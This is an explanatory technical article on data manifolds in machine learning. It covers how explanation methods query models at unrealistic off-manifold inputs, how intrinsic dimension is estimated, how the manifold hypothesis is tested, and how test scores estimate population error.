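# Data manifolds: the realistic part of input space, the population behind the data, and explanations that leave it

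## What a data manifold is

In machine learning, a data manifold is the part of a model's input space that real data can occupy. A model accepts any input of the right format, but the process that generates its data (people filling in forms, a camera pointed at a street, a laboratory instrument) can produce only some of those inputs, usually a very small fraction. The name comes from geometry, where a manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, like a curve or the surface of a ball. Researchers use the idea to explain why learning from high-dimensional data works, to build generators of images and sound, and to judge how much to trust a model's output at a given input. The idea is also important for methods that explain a model's predictions, because many of them compute the model's output at inputs that no real process would produce.

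### Models, features and explanation methods

A model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns an output. Each number is a feature, such as a salary, a blood pressure or the brightness of one pixel. The input space X is the set of all inputs that f can take, realistic or not. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) assume only that the model maps such a space to a single number. It may be a deep network, a collection of decision trees or anything else that does so.

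The output is an estimate of a label, the true answer for that input, such as whether the borrower repaid or which digit the picture shows. Training searches a family of functions for one whose outputs are close to the known labels in a set of examples. The resulting function has a value everywhere on X, including places where there was no example and places where there could not have been one. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits from greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features with 256 possible values each, which makes about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different inputs. f assigns a digit to every one of them, although nearly all look like television static.

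An explanation method is a procedure for finding out something about f, such as which features a prediction depends on. Some methods use the model's derivatives or look inside it, but a large family uses only f's outputs at chosen points. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) divides a number of well-known methods of this family into the four stages in its title. Suppose a bank wants to know how its loan model's output varies with salary. An analyst draws a hundred past applicants (sampling), changes every salary to 60,000 euros while keeping the other features the same (intervention), runs f on the altered rows (prediction), and averages the hundred outputs (aggregation). Repeating this for other salaries gives a curve, the partial dependence plot.

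The intervention stage creates new inputs, and the procedure doesn't check whether they describe realistic people. For example, one of the hundred rows may belong to a nineteen-year-old in her first year at university, whose income the intervention changes to 60,000 euros.

### Freiesleben's definition

Practitioners often speak of "the data manifold" without defining it. Timo Freiesleben's 2020 paper *Counterfactual Explanations & Adversarial Examples* compares altered inputs that explain a model's decision with those that fool it. Its glossary defines a data manifold as a subset, often a hypersurface, of the joint space X × Y of inputs and outputs that "arises naturally from a data-generating mechanism". The manifold contains the statistical population, and the training and test data are usually a sample from that population.

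The manifold is determined by the data-generating mechanism, which is the real-world process, including measurement, that produces each row of numbers and its label. For loan applications, the mechanism includes the job market, the cost of living, the wording of the bank's form and the clerk who types in the answers. The manifold is therefore a fact about the world and does not depend on any model. It stays the same if the bank retrains its classifier f or switches to a competitor's, but it changes if the bank opens a branch in another country, even though f has not changed. Showing how the mechanism confines the data to a thin region, by turning a few hidden quantities into many features, requires a separate derivation.

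The manifold is a subset of X × Y, so some of X × Y lies outside it. Freiesleben makes the same point using random variables. The values that the real-world variables take form a set inside X, and if that set is smaller than X, the model is defined on points that do not realistically occur. The word "naturally" is less precise. If a prankster types a negative number into a web form, the resulting row counts as a product of the mechanism only if pranksters are considered part of the mechanism, as they probably should be for a fraud detector.

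The statistical population is the whole collection of cases from which the data come. Freiesleben writes that the manifold "encompasses" the population, so the manifold can be larger. It can contain a combination of salary and savings that a person could have but that nobody in the population has. Training and test examples both come from the manifold, so a high test score is evidence about f there but little evidence about f anywhere else. The word "usually" in the definition allows for developers who add artificial examples to their training data.

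### Pets and salaries

Freiesleben illustrates the definition with a toy classifier that approves or rejects loan applications based on two features, the applicant's yearly salary and number of pets. The input space is a plane, with pets along one axis and salary along the other, and a line (the decision boundary) separates the approved inputs from the rejected ones. An applicant with one pet and a salary of 28,000 euros is narrowly rejected. Earning 1,000 euros more would move the applicant across the line, and so would having two more pets.

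The training data cover only a scatter of points in this plane. Freiesleben distinguishes three kinds of input that they lack.

An input that describes a person with a negative number of pets is *meaningless*. It is in X because X consists of numbers, but no state of affairs corresponds to it, so it is off the manifold. The same is true of any input with half a pet. The manifold in this example is therefore a row of parallel line segments, one for each whole number of pets, with empty strips between them. The classifier still outputs a decision for every point in those strips.

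An input that describes a person with five million pets is *unrealistic*. The description makes sense, but no one expects to meet such a person. This input is also off the manifold, though on weaker grounds, because Freiesleben says only that such an input most likely does not occur.

A person with 29,000 euros and four pets, by contrast, is *unseen but realistic*. The point is on the manifold and is missing from the data only because the sample included no such person. If such a person applies tomorrow, the bank will eventually learn the true label and can check whether f was right.

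The training set does not show these differences, because minus two pets, five million pets, and four pets on an income of 29,000 euros are all absent from it. Telling them apart requires either knowing something about people and pets or inferring the shape of the manifold from the examples in the set.

One point in the glossary has 22 pets and a salary of 10,000 euros a year. Each value is realistic on its own, but pets cost money, and Freiesleben places the combination far outside the manifold. A list of permitted ranges for each feature would not exclude this point, because it ignores the dependence between the features. An analyst breaks that dependence by overwriting one column and leaving the others alone. The toy classifier approves the application, so with a poorly chosen measure of distance, a search for the nearest approved neighbour of an applicant with no pets and the same salary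 could return this point. The explanation would then amount to advice to get 22 pets. Freiesleben adds that the problem is worse for images, where each pixel depends strongly on its neighbours.

### Hypersurfaces, pairs and degrees

The definition is loose in a few places, and since other authors settle them differently, it helps to know where they are.

"Hypersurface" is too narrow if taken strictly, because a hypersurface has exactly one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a sheet in a room or a line on a page. Data manifolds usually have far fewer. Suppose the bank records yearly salary, monthly salary and yearly salary in dollars at a fixed exchange rate. One number determines all three features, so the realistic inputs form a one-dimensional line in three-dimensional space. With thousands of pixels, the difference in dimensions is typically much larger. "Manifold" is also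 used loosely. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of inputs that fool classifiers, notes that machine learning uses the word for connected points that a small number of dimensions can approximate well, and that this number may change from place to place, as it does where a manifold crosses itself. According to *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), some researchers also allow singularities, where the shape is not smooth, and some require only that most of the probability lie near a manifold. The parallel segments in the pet example are not connected. In practice, "data manifold" means the realistic region, which is presumed to be thin.

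Authors also differ over which space the manifold belongs to. Freiesleben's general statement puts it among input–label pairs, but in the pet example only the inputs decide whether a point is in or out. *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* (2025) defines one set for the inputs that can occur and another for the pairs (x, y) in which x can occur and y can occur as an output with that x. A realistic input with a wrong label can belong to the first set while the pair falls outside the second. For example, if every applicant with 200,000 euros and no debts repays, such an applicant is a realistic input, but the pair of that applicant and "defaulted" is outside the set of pairs. An explanation method chooses inputs and leaves the output to f, so the set of inputs is the relevant one for explanations. A point is on-manifold if the data-generating mechanism could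 have produced it as an input, and off-manifold otherwise.

A deeper difficulty is that realism comes in degrees. Having six pets on 20,000 euros is not unusual, twelve is rare, and 22 is hard to believe, but no exact number marks the limit of what is possible. A point is either in a set or not, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

One way to define the manifold is to describe the data by a probability distribution and take its support, which *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* glosses as the "smallest set of probability 1". A point belongs to the support if there is any probability at all in its immediate surroundings, so rare inputs count too. But if measurement error follows a bell curve, every input has some positive density, so the support is the whole space and nothing is off-manifold. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) addresses this problem in diffusion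 models, which work with noisy data because they generate images by removing noise in steps. It defines the manifold at each step as the set of points whose density is at least some chosen ε.

A threshold restores a boundary, but the boundary depends on both ε and the scale of measurement. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives an example. Suppose a feature x follows the exponential distribution with rate 1, whose density is e⁻ˣ for positive x. With ε = 0.01, values up to about 4.6 are on the manifold and the rest are off. If we record y = e⁻ˣ instead of x, the same data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the density is 1, so every value is on the manifold. The support doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because a continuous and reversible change of scale maps the old support onto the new one point by point.

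Theis has a more basic objection to judging realism by probability. If a program simulates tosses of a coin with a very slight bias towards 1, its single most probable output is an unbroken run of 1s, but anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug. The run is in the support, since the program can produce it, and it passes any density threshold that some other sequence passes, yet it is not a plausible sample. Theis proposes the score −log P(x) − K(x), where P(x) is the probability of x under the distribution and K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. Higher scores mean less realistic samples. A long run of 1s scores high because a tiny program prints it. K is uncomputable, so the score is an ideal to approximate, and Theis concedes that no formal notion of realism is widely accepted.

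Realism is relative to a distribution. As Theis observes, a scanned handwritten digit is realistic as a digit but unrealistic as a natural photograph. Calling an input off-manifold therefore has a definite meaning only once the mechanism is named. Realism can also be a property of a collection. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) describes a common standard in data compression under which a large set of reconstructed images should be statistically indistinguishable from a set of originals. A thousand applications that all report 29,000 euros and four pets would fail that standard, although each of them is on the manifold. Manifold membership is a weaker condition, but it applies to each query separately, which suits explanation methods because they work one query at a time.

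Despite this vagueness, some inputs are clearly off the manifold. The applicant with −2 pets is off it under any of these definitions that respects what the feature means, and a picture of static is off the manifold of handwritten digits. Sarpong and Commey count off-manifold perturbations among the common failure modes of attribution methods. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, grant that off-manifold queries can help with debugging and robustness checks, but hold that for most purposes people want to know how a model behaves on inputs it is at least supposedly qualified to handle.

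Freiesleben calls an input misclassified if the output of f differs from the true label, and he notes that an unrealistic input may have no true label. When the classifier approves the person with 22 pets and 10,000 euros, the approval may therefore be neither correct nor incorrect. A partial dependence plot would still average that output in with the rest, although it is unclear what an output of f means at a point that never occurs in the world.

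## How a data-generating mechanism confines data to a thin subset

A loan applicant may have to report salary, rent, savings, tax paid and twenty other things, but a few facts about the applicant's job and household largely determine all the answers. Statisticians call such unobserved facts latent variables. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) use them to derive the data manifold in a few lines. The paper is about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, but the derivation involves only the data.

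### From latent variables to constraints

Suppose that d latent variables z₁, …, z_d produce the n features:

xᵢ = gᵢ(z₁, …, z_d; ηᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

The function gᵢ is the part of the mechanism that produces feature i, and ηᵢ is the noise in that feature, such as a rounding error. If the noise is negligible, a data point can change only when a latent variable changes. There are d latent variables, so the point can move in d independent directions and still be one the mechanism could have produced. The number d is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

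If n is larger than d, the features cannot all vary freely. In principle we can use d of them to work out the latent variables and then put the results into the other n − d functions. Each leftover feature is then a function of the first d features, and moving everything to one side gives an equation. Frye and colleagues write these n − d constraints as

Ψₖ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, for k = 1, …, n − d.

For example, the bank that records yearly salary, monthly salary and yearly salary in dollars has n = 3 and d = 1, so its data satisfy two constraints, x₁ − 12x₂ = 0 and x₃ − rx₁ = 0, where r is the exchange rate. A causal model, which specifies how some features produce others, implies constraints of the same kind.

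### The area of a rectangle

Suppose a dataset describes rectangles by length x₁, width x₂ and area x₃. There are two latent variables, the true length and the true width, and area is their product. With n = 3 and d = 2 there is one constraint:

Ψ(x) = x₃ − x₁x₂ = 0.

The points that satisfy it form a curved surface in three-dimensional space. This is a hypersurface in the strict sense.

A rectangle with length 2, width 3 and area 6 is the point (2, 3, 6). Making it longer moves the point in the direction (1, 0, 3), because each extra unit of length adds three units of area. Making it wider moves the point in the direction (0, 1, 2). These two directions and their combinations run along the surface and are called tangent directions. The normal direction, at right angles to both, is (−3, −2, 1). A step in that direction would reduce the length and width but increase the area, which is impossible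 for a rectangle.

Now suppose an analyst wants to know how a model's output depends on area. She keeps the length and width of (2, 3, 6) and copies in the area of another rectangle, (4, 5, 20). The result, (2, 3, 20), is a splice, an artificial input that joins feature values from different data points. The constraint now gives 20 − 2·3 = 14 instead of 0. The five other ways to mix the two rectangles give −14, −6, −4, 8 and 10. If all sides have positive length, a splice of two rectangles stays on the surface only when the swapped feature has the same value in both, so that the swap changes nothing.

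The 14 is the error in the equation, not the splice's distance from the surface. If we wrote the same surface as x₃/(x₁x₂) − 1 = 0, the error would be 2.33. The nearest point on the surface is a rectangle of about 4.10 by 4.77, roughly 2.8 units away if we treat a unit of length and a unit of area as equally long. The midpoint of the two original rectangles, (3, 4, 13), is also off the surface, with an area 1 too large, because a straight line between two points on a curved surface generally leaves the surface.

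### Smoothness, crossings and noise

The count of d directions and n − d constraints holds only if the functions gᵢ are smooth and the latent variables have independent effects. Continuity is not enough, because a single latent variable can then fill two dimensions, as in the continuous curve Giuseppe Peano described in 1890, which passes through every point of a square. If two latent variables only ever enter as their sum, they count as one. Even smooth functions can produce a sharp point where their first derivatives are all zero, as the curve (z², z³) does at z = 0.

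The surface must not cross itself either. A figure of eight is one-dimensional nearly everywhere, but at the crossing it has two tangent lines instead of one, and no neighbourhood of that point looks like a piece of a line. Mathematicians measure how far a shape is from this problem by its reach, the largest distance τ such that every point closer to the shape than τ has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. Two flat, parallel sheets 2 centimetres apart have a reach of 1 centimetre, and a curve that crosses itself has a reach of zero.

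Noise is a bigger complication. If we counted each ηᵢ as another latent variable, there would be n + d of them and no constraints would remain. The derivation therefore works only if the noise is small compared with the effects of the real latent variables, and Frye and colleagues state it in the limit of small noise. With a little noise, the constraints hold approximately. A surveyor with decent instruments might record (2.00, 3.00, 6.02), which misses the constraint by 0.02, while the splice misses it by 700 times as much.

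Noise thickens the surface into a shell, and the kind of noise determines whether the shell has an edge. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, describe a standard model in which each data point starts on the surface and moves off it in a normal direction by a random distance of at most σ, where σ is smaller than the reach. That shell ends at distance σ. Bell-curve noise leaves no edge because the density fades gradually with distance from the surface. This difference affects the training of image generators. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) reports a training loss that fluctuated irregularly on ordinary photographs but converged once a small amount of bell-curve noise was added, because the noisy data have nonzero density everywhere.

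Even a thin shell can have almost no data on the surface at its centre. If each of the n features has independent noise of standard deviation σ, a typical point lies about σ√(n − d) from the d-dimensional surface. For a 784-pixel digit image with brightness between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.01, this distance is roughly a quarter, the same as changing one pixel by a quarter of its range.

### How many dimensions images have

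The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) gives the usual motivation, which is that the world has fewer degrees of freedom than our measurements of it. For example, the pixels of a photograph cannot all vary independently, because they depend on a smaller number of factors, such as the positions of objects in the scene and the lighting.

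For some artificial data we know this is true, because someone wrote the functions gᵢ. Koulakis and Seibold use dSprites, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel greyscale pictures, each of a square, an ellipse or a heart. A program sets four quantities for each picture: size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. For each shape, therefore, n = 4,096 and d = 4, which leaves 4,092 constraints. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows the functions or the number of latent variables, so researchers have to estimate d from the data.

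The older way to do this is to count neighbours. In a sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius around one point quadruples the number of others within it. On a line the number doubles, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. So the rate at which the count grows with the radius reveals d. If T_j is the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the maximum likelihood estimate of d from k neighbours is

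d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, with the sum over j = 1, …, k − 1.

For example, if the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the two logarithms are 0.69 and 0.22, their average is 0.46, and the estimate is about 2.2.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to well-known image collections, with k between 3 and 20. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, which has 150,528 numbers per picture. To check the method, they held all but ten of an image generator's 128 latent variables at zero and estimated the dimension of the pictures it produced, which was near ten. They also found that a network needs more examples to learn a task when the images have a higher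 intrinsic dimension, but enlarging the images makes little difference.

Those estimates are almost certainly too low, because they assume that a point's neighbours are close by, which isn't true in high dimensions. Among N points spread over a d-dimensional region, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks only like N^(−1/d). With 60,000 digits and d = 100, this factor is about 0.9, so a digit's neighbourhood extends over much of the dataset, and the count stops growing as 2ᵈ where the data run out. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) showed this effect on data whose dimension they had set, and proposed an alternative method.

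Their alternative uses a diffusion model. By learning to remove noise, the model also learns the direction in which the data become denser fastest from any noisy image. Close to the manifold, this direction points straight back at it, so it is a normal direction. Stanczuk and colleagues take a data point, add a little random noise, use the trained model to compute the direction back, and repeat this 4n times. The number of independent directions among the results is n − d, which is the number of constraints at that point. Subtracting it from n gives the intrinsic dimension.

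| Data | True dimension | From neighbour distances | From a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-dimensional sphere | 10 | 9–10 | 11 |
| 50-dimensional sphere | 50 | 34–36 | 51 |
| Pictures of squares | 100 | 34–38 | 100 |
| Pictures of blurred blobs | 100 | 35–40 | 98 |
| MNIST digits | unknown | 13–14 | up to 152 |

Both methods do well at ten dimensions, where Pope and colleagues ran their check. At a hundred, the neighbour-distance method underestimates the dimension by nearly two thirds. For MNIST, the diffusion estimate ranges from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Stanczuk and colleagues found some independent support for numbers of this size by training networks to compress the digits into a given number of values and restore them. The restoration error was still falling steeply at 13 or 14 values and levelled off near the diffusion estimate.

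Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the underestimate of intrinsic dimension gets much worse as the true dimension rises. They also point out that the layers of an ordinary neural network cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through them, yet neighbour-based estimates typically go up in the early layers.

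Diffusion-based estimates also have problems. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use the fact that noise spreads probability off the manifold only along its n − d normal directions. When the added noise is small and has standard deviation e^δ, the log-density at a data point changes with δ at a rate of about d − n. They compute this rate from a trained diffusion model and get average estimates of d of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. But those figures come from a simple network architecture. With the architecture that produces better pictures of more complex subjects, their automatic procedure for choosing the noise level no longer gave sensible estimates.

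The choice of noise level matters because intrinsic dimension depends on scale. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with the surface of a thin doughnut. Up close, the surface is two-dimensional, and their estimate at low noise is 2. From far away it looks like a one-dimensional ring, and with more noise the estimate drops to 1. Photographs have fine grain from the camera's sensor, which varies in about as many directions as there are pixels, so the dimension of a set of photographs means its dimension at a scale coarse enough to ignore the grain.

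For off-manifold queries, the disagreement between these estimates makes little difference, because most directions lead off the manifold either way. With 784 pixels, 13 dimensions would leave 771 constraints and 152 would leave 632. Even if the ImageNet estimate of 43 were too low by a factor of a hundred, more than 97% of the directions in its input space would still lead off the manifold. A worse problem is that an estimator returns a number for any data, including data that do not lie near a manifold.

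### Testing the manifold hypothesis

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it is allowed to twist enough. Every dataset is finite, so requiring only that the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional manifold rules out almost nothing. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves a stronger result for two-dimensional surfaces. Given any finite set of points and the distances between them, some smooth closed surface contains corresponding points whose distances along the surface match the given ones as closely as we like. A test of the manifold hypothesis therefore has to limit how large and how contorted the manifold may be.

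Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, do this. The user of their test picks a dimension d, a largest volume V (meaning length for a curve and area for a surface), a smallest reach τ and a tolerance ε. The fit of a manifold is the mean squared distance between it and a random data point. From a sample, the algorithm then reports one of two findings:

- Some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C fits to within Cε.
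- No d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ fits to within ε/C.

C is a constant that depends only on d, and the user also sets δ, the probability of a wrong report. At least one of the findings is always true. Both are true if a manifold fits under the looser limits but none fits under the tighter ones, and in that case the algorithm may report either.

The number of examples it needs is of the order of

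(N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where N = V(τ⁻ᵈ + (ετ)^(−d/2)).

The formula does not include the number of features n, so a test on megapixel photographs needs no more examples than one on thumbnails with the same d, V and τ. But the number of examples rises steeply with d. For d = 10, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N is about 10¹⁵ and the formula requires more than 10¹⁹ examples, not counting its logarithmic factor. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of examples. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that the paper omits the values of key constants, which makes the test impossible to use in practice. Fefferman and colleagues made the hypothesis precise, but their test has not established whether photographs satisfy it.

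### Several pieces, with different dimensions

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), Brown, Caterini and colleagues doubt that image data have a single dimension, because describing a handwritten 8 should take more quantities than describing a handwritten 1. They propose that image data lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one for each class of image.

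Brown and colleagues tested whether the pieces are separate by using a limitation of image generators. Many generators turn random numbers into a picture with a continuous function, which cannot split a connected region into separate pieces. If the 2s and the 8s are separate, a single generator that covers both must also produce some pictures in between. The researchers compared one generator for all classes with a set of generators, one per class, using the same total computation. They scored the pictures by a standard measure of distance from real ones, where lower is better. The separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data at random instead worsened the scores to 23.7 and 154.7, so the improvement does not come just from having more generators.

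The results on the other datasets fit this pattern less well. For SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the random split scored better than the split by class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few pictures per class. Where separate generators did better, the reason may be that a single class is easier to learn than ten, which could help even if narrow regions of data connected the classes.

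The evidence that classes differ in dimension is better. Brown and colleagues found that neighbour-based estimates vary widely between classes in every dataset they tried except SVHN. These estimates are too low, but a bias that grows with the true dimension would tend to shrink real differences between classes. The diffusion estimates, which come from an unrelated method, also differ between classes, with 66 for the 1s and 152 for the 9s.

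Besides falling into separate pieces, data can fail to form a manifold by branching or by changing dimension from place to place. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that most real-world data do both, and that the manifold hypothesis is therefore misnamed. The letter Y, for example, is one-dimensional but is not a manifold, because three arms meet at one point. Conversely, a sphere of 999,999 dimensions in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. When practitioners say that data lie on a manifold, they usually mean that the data have low dimension.

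Even that description may be wrong for large images. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) proposes that nearby pixels depend on each other while distant ones can be independent. The number of free directions would then grow with the size of the image. Small patches would still be tightly constrained, and Fefferman and colleagues cite a study that supports this, in which 3 by 3 pixel patches from natural images lie close to a two-dimensional surface in a nine-dimensional space. On this view, a splice that swaps one pixel would usually be unrealistic, but one that swaps the whole upper left corner might be realistic except along the seam.

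### Categories, words and tokens

The derivation assumes that features can vary continuously, but many can't. The number of pets is a whole number, and a yes-or-no answer has two values. If all the features are discrete, the realistic inputs are isolated points and the intrinsic dimension is zero. There are no tangent directions, because a feature can't change gradually from "married" to "single".

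Suppose a bank's form offers five employment categories, and the bank stores the answer as five features, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the rest. This constrains the features to add up to 1 in every real row, so only 5 of the 32 combinations of zeros and ones are realistic. Mixing these features from two applicants who chose different categories can produce a row that describes someone as both retired and a student, or as having no category at all.

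A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, using a table learned in training. Schulte and Rügamer observe that a finite set of tokens gives a finite set of vectors, so the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings is zero. The same holds for sequences of finite length.

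This is true, but the vectors could still be scattered over a smooth, low-dimensional surface, as the pixels on a screen can depict a curve. Robinson and colleagues tested for this in GPT-2 and three larger open models. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold, the slope equals the dimension, so it should stay constant as long as r is smaller than the reach. A statistically significant change in slope counts against the manifold hypothesis at that token.

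The test rejected the hypothesis in all four models, at 68 tokens of GPT-2, 54 of Pythia 6.9B, 40 of Mistral 7B and 33 of Llemma 7B, and the strongest rejections were far beyond what chance would explain. These are small fractions, 68 out of 50,257 in the case of GPT-2, but a single true exception is enough to refute a claim about the whole set, and a failure to reject is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens. In GPT-2, the middle half of the tokens had estimates between 20 and 531 at small distances. Robinson and colleagues suspect that some irregularities come from words with more than one meaning, such as "monitor" and "affect". Many of the other irregular tokens are fragments of words.

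This result has two limitations. The test needs a value for the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by looking at plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a more sharply curved manifold could still fit. More importantly, the embedding table is part of the model, not a product of the data-generating mechanism. Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B use the same list of tokens, but their irregular tokens differ. The result is a reason not to assume smooth geometry for the numbers inside a network, but it is only indirect evidence about which texts people write.

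There are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten GPT-2 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Splicing "The judge dismissed the case" with "My aunt grows tomatoes here" word by word can produce "The aunt dismissed the here". We can tell that this sentence is off the manifold, in the loose sense of being outside the realistic region, without defining a smooth surface.

### What a weaker hypothesis keeps

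A weaker assumption than a manifold is that the support has a lower dimension than the input space but may branch, cross itself or consist of separate pieces. Such a set has no volume in the full space, so a point chosen at random from the input space lands on it with probability zero. *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching* (2025) makes an assumption of this type. It models data as a function of a few latent variables plus Gaussian noise and does not require the surface to have positive reach, so the surface may cross itself.

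With noise, the volume that the data occupies is tiny rather than zero. In an n-dimensional input space, a thin shell of thickness r around a d-dimensional set has volume roughly proportional to r^(n − d). For n = 784 and d = 152, halving the thickness divides the volume by 2⁶³², or about 10¹⁹⁰. For discrete data, we can replace volume with the share of combinations that are realistic, but we lose the local geometry. Tangent and normal directions exist only where the set is smooth, so any argument about explanations that uses them needs more than low volume.

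A splice can stay within the data's subset even when that subset has low volume, because a splice is not a random point of the input space. Suppose a sensor is stuck, so that x₃ = 5 in every row, while x₁ and x₂ vary independently. The data lie on a flat sheet with no volume and satisfy x₃ − 5 = 0. Every splice satisfies this constraint too, since x₃ is the same in all rows. Frye and colleagues write that splices "generically" break the constraints, which allows for exceptions like this one. A splice can break a constraint only if the constraint links features taken from different rows, as x₃ − x₁x₂ = 0 does when the area x₃ comes from a different rectangle than the sides x₁ and x₂.

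## The statistical population and the samples drawn from it

The equation x₃ = x₁x₂ determines which lists of length, width and area can describe a rectangle, but not which rectangles people make. A tile factory and a carpet warehouse both produce data on this surface. The tiles cluster in one corner, with sides of a few centimetres, while the carpets spread over a region with sides of several metres. Two tile factories can also make the same range of sizes, but one mostly small tiles and the other mostly large ones. Statisticians would say these data come from different populations. The manifold is where cases can occur, and the population determines how often they occur in each part of it.

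### Two senses of "population"

A population can be a finite collection of cases, such as all the loan applications a bank received last year. It can also be a probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs and labels, which represents the mechanism that generates the data. The distribution assigns a probability to each region of inputs and labels, for example 0.02 to applicants who earn between 28,000 and 30,000 euros and later default.

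*Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares a distribution to a fixed table. Each row describes a kind of person and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. We sample by picking rows at random in proportion to their weights, and we can do this as often as we like without changing the table. Real populations change, sometimes because of the model itself. If a school gives extra help to the students whom a model flags as likely to drop out, fewer of them will drop out, and a fixed table of students and outcomes can't represent that change.

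The two senses can differ on unseen cases. An applicant with 29,000 euros and four pets may be missing from last year's applications but still be in the support of p. The second sense is therefore more convenient for questions about future cases, although it requires an assumption about people who have not applied.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, think the assumption that data are sampled from a true distribution is often unjustified in social settings. Suppose that three of several million applicants share a certain combination of very high income and other favourable features, and that two of the three default. A lender would be unwise to conclude that the true probability of default for such people is two thirds, because one more applicant could change the figure a lot, as could counting twenty years of applications instead of ten. Höltgen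 and Williamson conclude that no true distribution exists and that researchers should often work with finite populations instead, though they accept distributions as a useful idealisation for cases such as gambling devices. Their objection is strongest against exact probabilities for rare combinations of features, and weaker against coarser statements, such as that a certain kind of applicant is common, rare or absent.

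### What a test score estimates

We usually assume that training and test data are independent draws from p, so every case comes from the same distribution and knowing one case doesn't help predict the next. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) notes that sampling a finite population with replacement produces such data, which connects the two senses. Real datasets rarely include the same applicant twice, but this makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the population.

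A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the output f(x) is when the true label is y. The simplest one is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss is the average over the population,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p.

Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because p is unknown. But if m test cases are drawn independently from p and played no part in choosing f, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of R(f). The average loss on the training data is a biased estimate, because training adjusts f to make that average small.

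*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the standard theory to tests of language models. If a model answers a fraction a of m independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(a(1 − a)/m). For 95% accuracy on 1,000 cases, this is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4%. The formula contains neither the size of the population nor the number of features, so a thousand test cases are as informative about the average over a billion photographs as about the average over a million short forms.

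A thousand cases can tell us this much only if they are independent. One reading-comprehension benchmark has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. When Miller took this into account, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, points out that many published scores for language models have no error bar.

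Höltgen and Williamson show that a similar guarantee is possible without any distribution. They take a finite collection of cases and consider every way of drawing a training set from it. If the training set is large enough and the family of functions is not too flexible, then for the vast majority of draws the error on the training set is close to the error on the remaining cases. This replaces probability with counting. The guarantee does not help if the actual training set is one of the exceptions, as it may well be when someone has selected the cases for a reason.

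### Rare and absent regions

A model can do well on average and still do badly in a small part of the population. Suppose a realistic region has probability 0.001. A test set of 1,000 cases will contain one case from it on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. If f is wrong on every case in the region, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is a seventh of the standard error. We would need about a million test cases to estimate accuracy inside the region as precisely as the overall accuracy.

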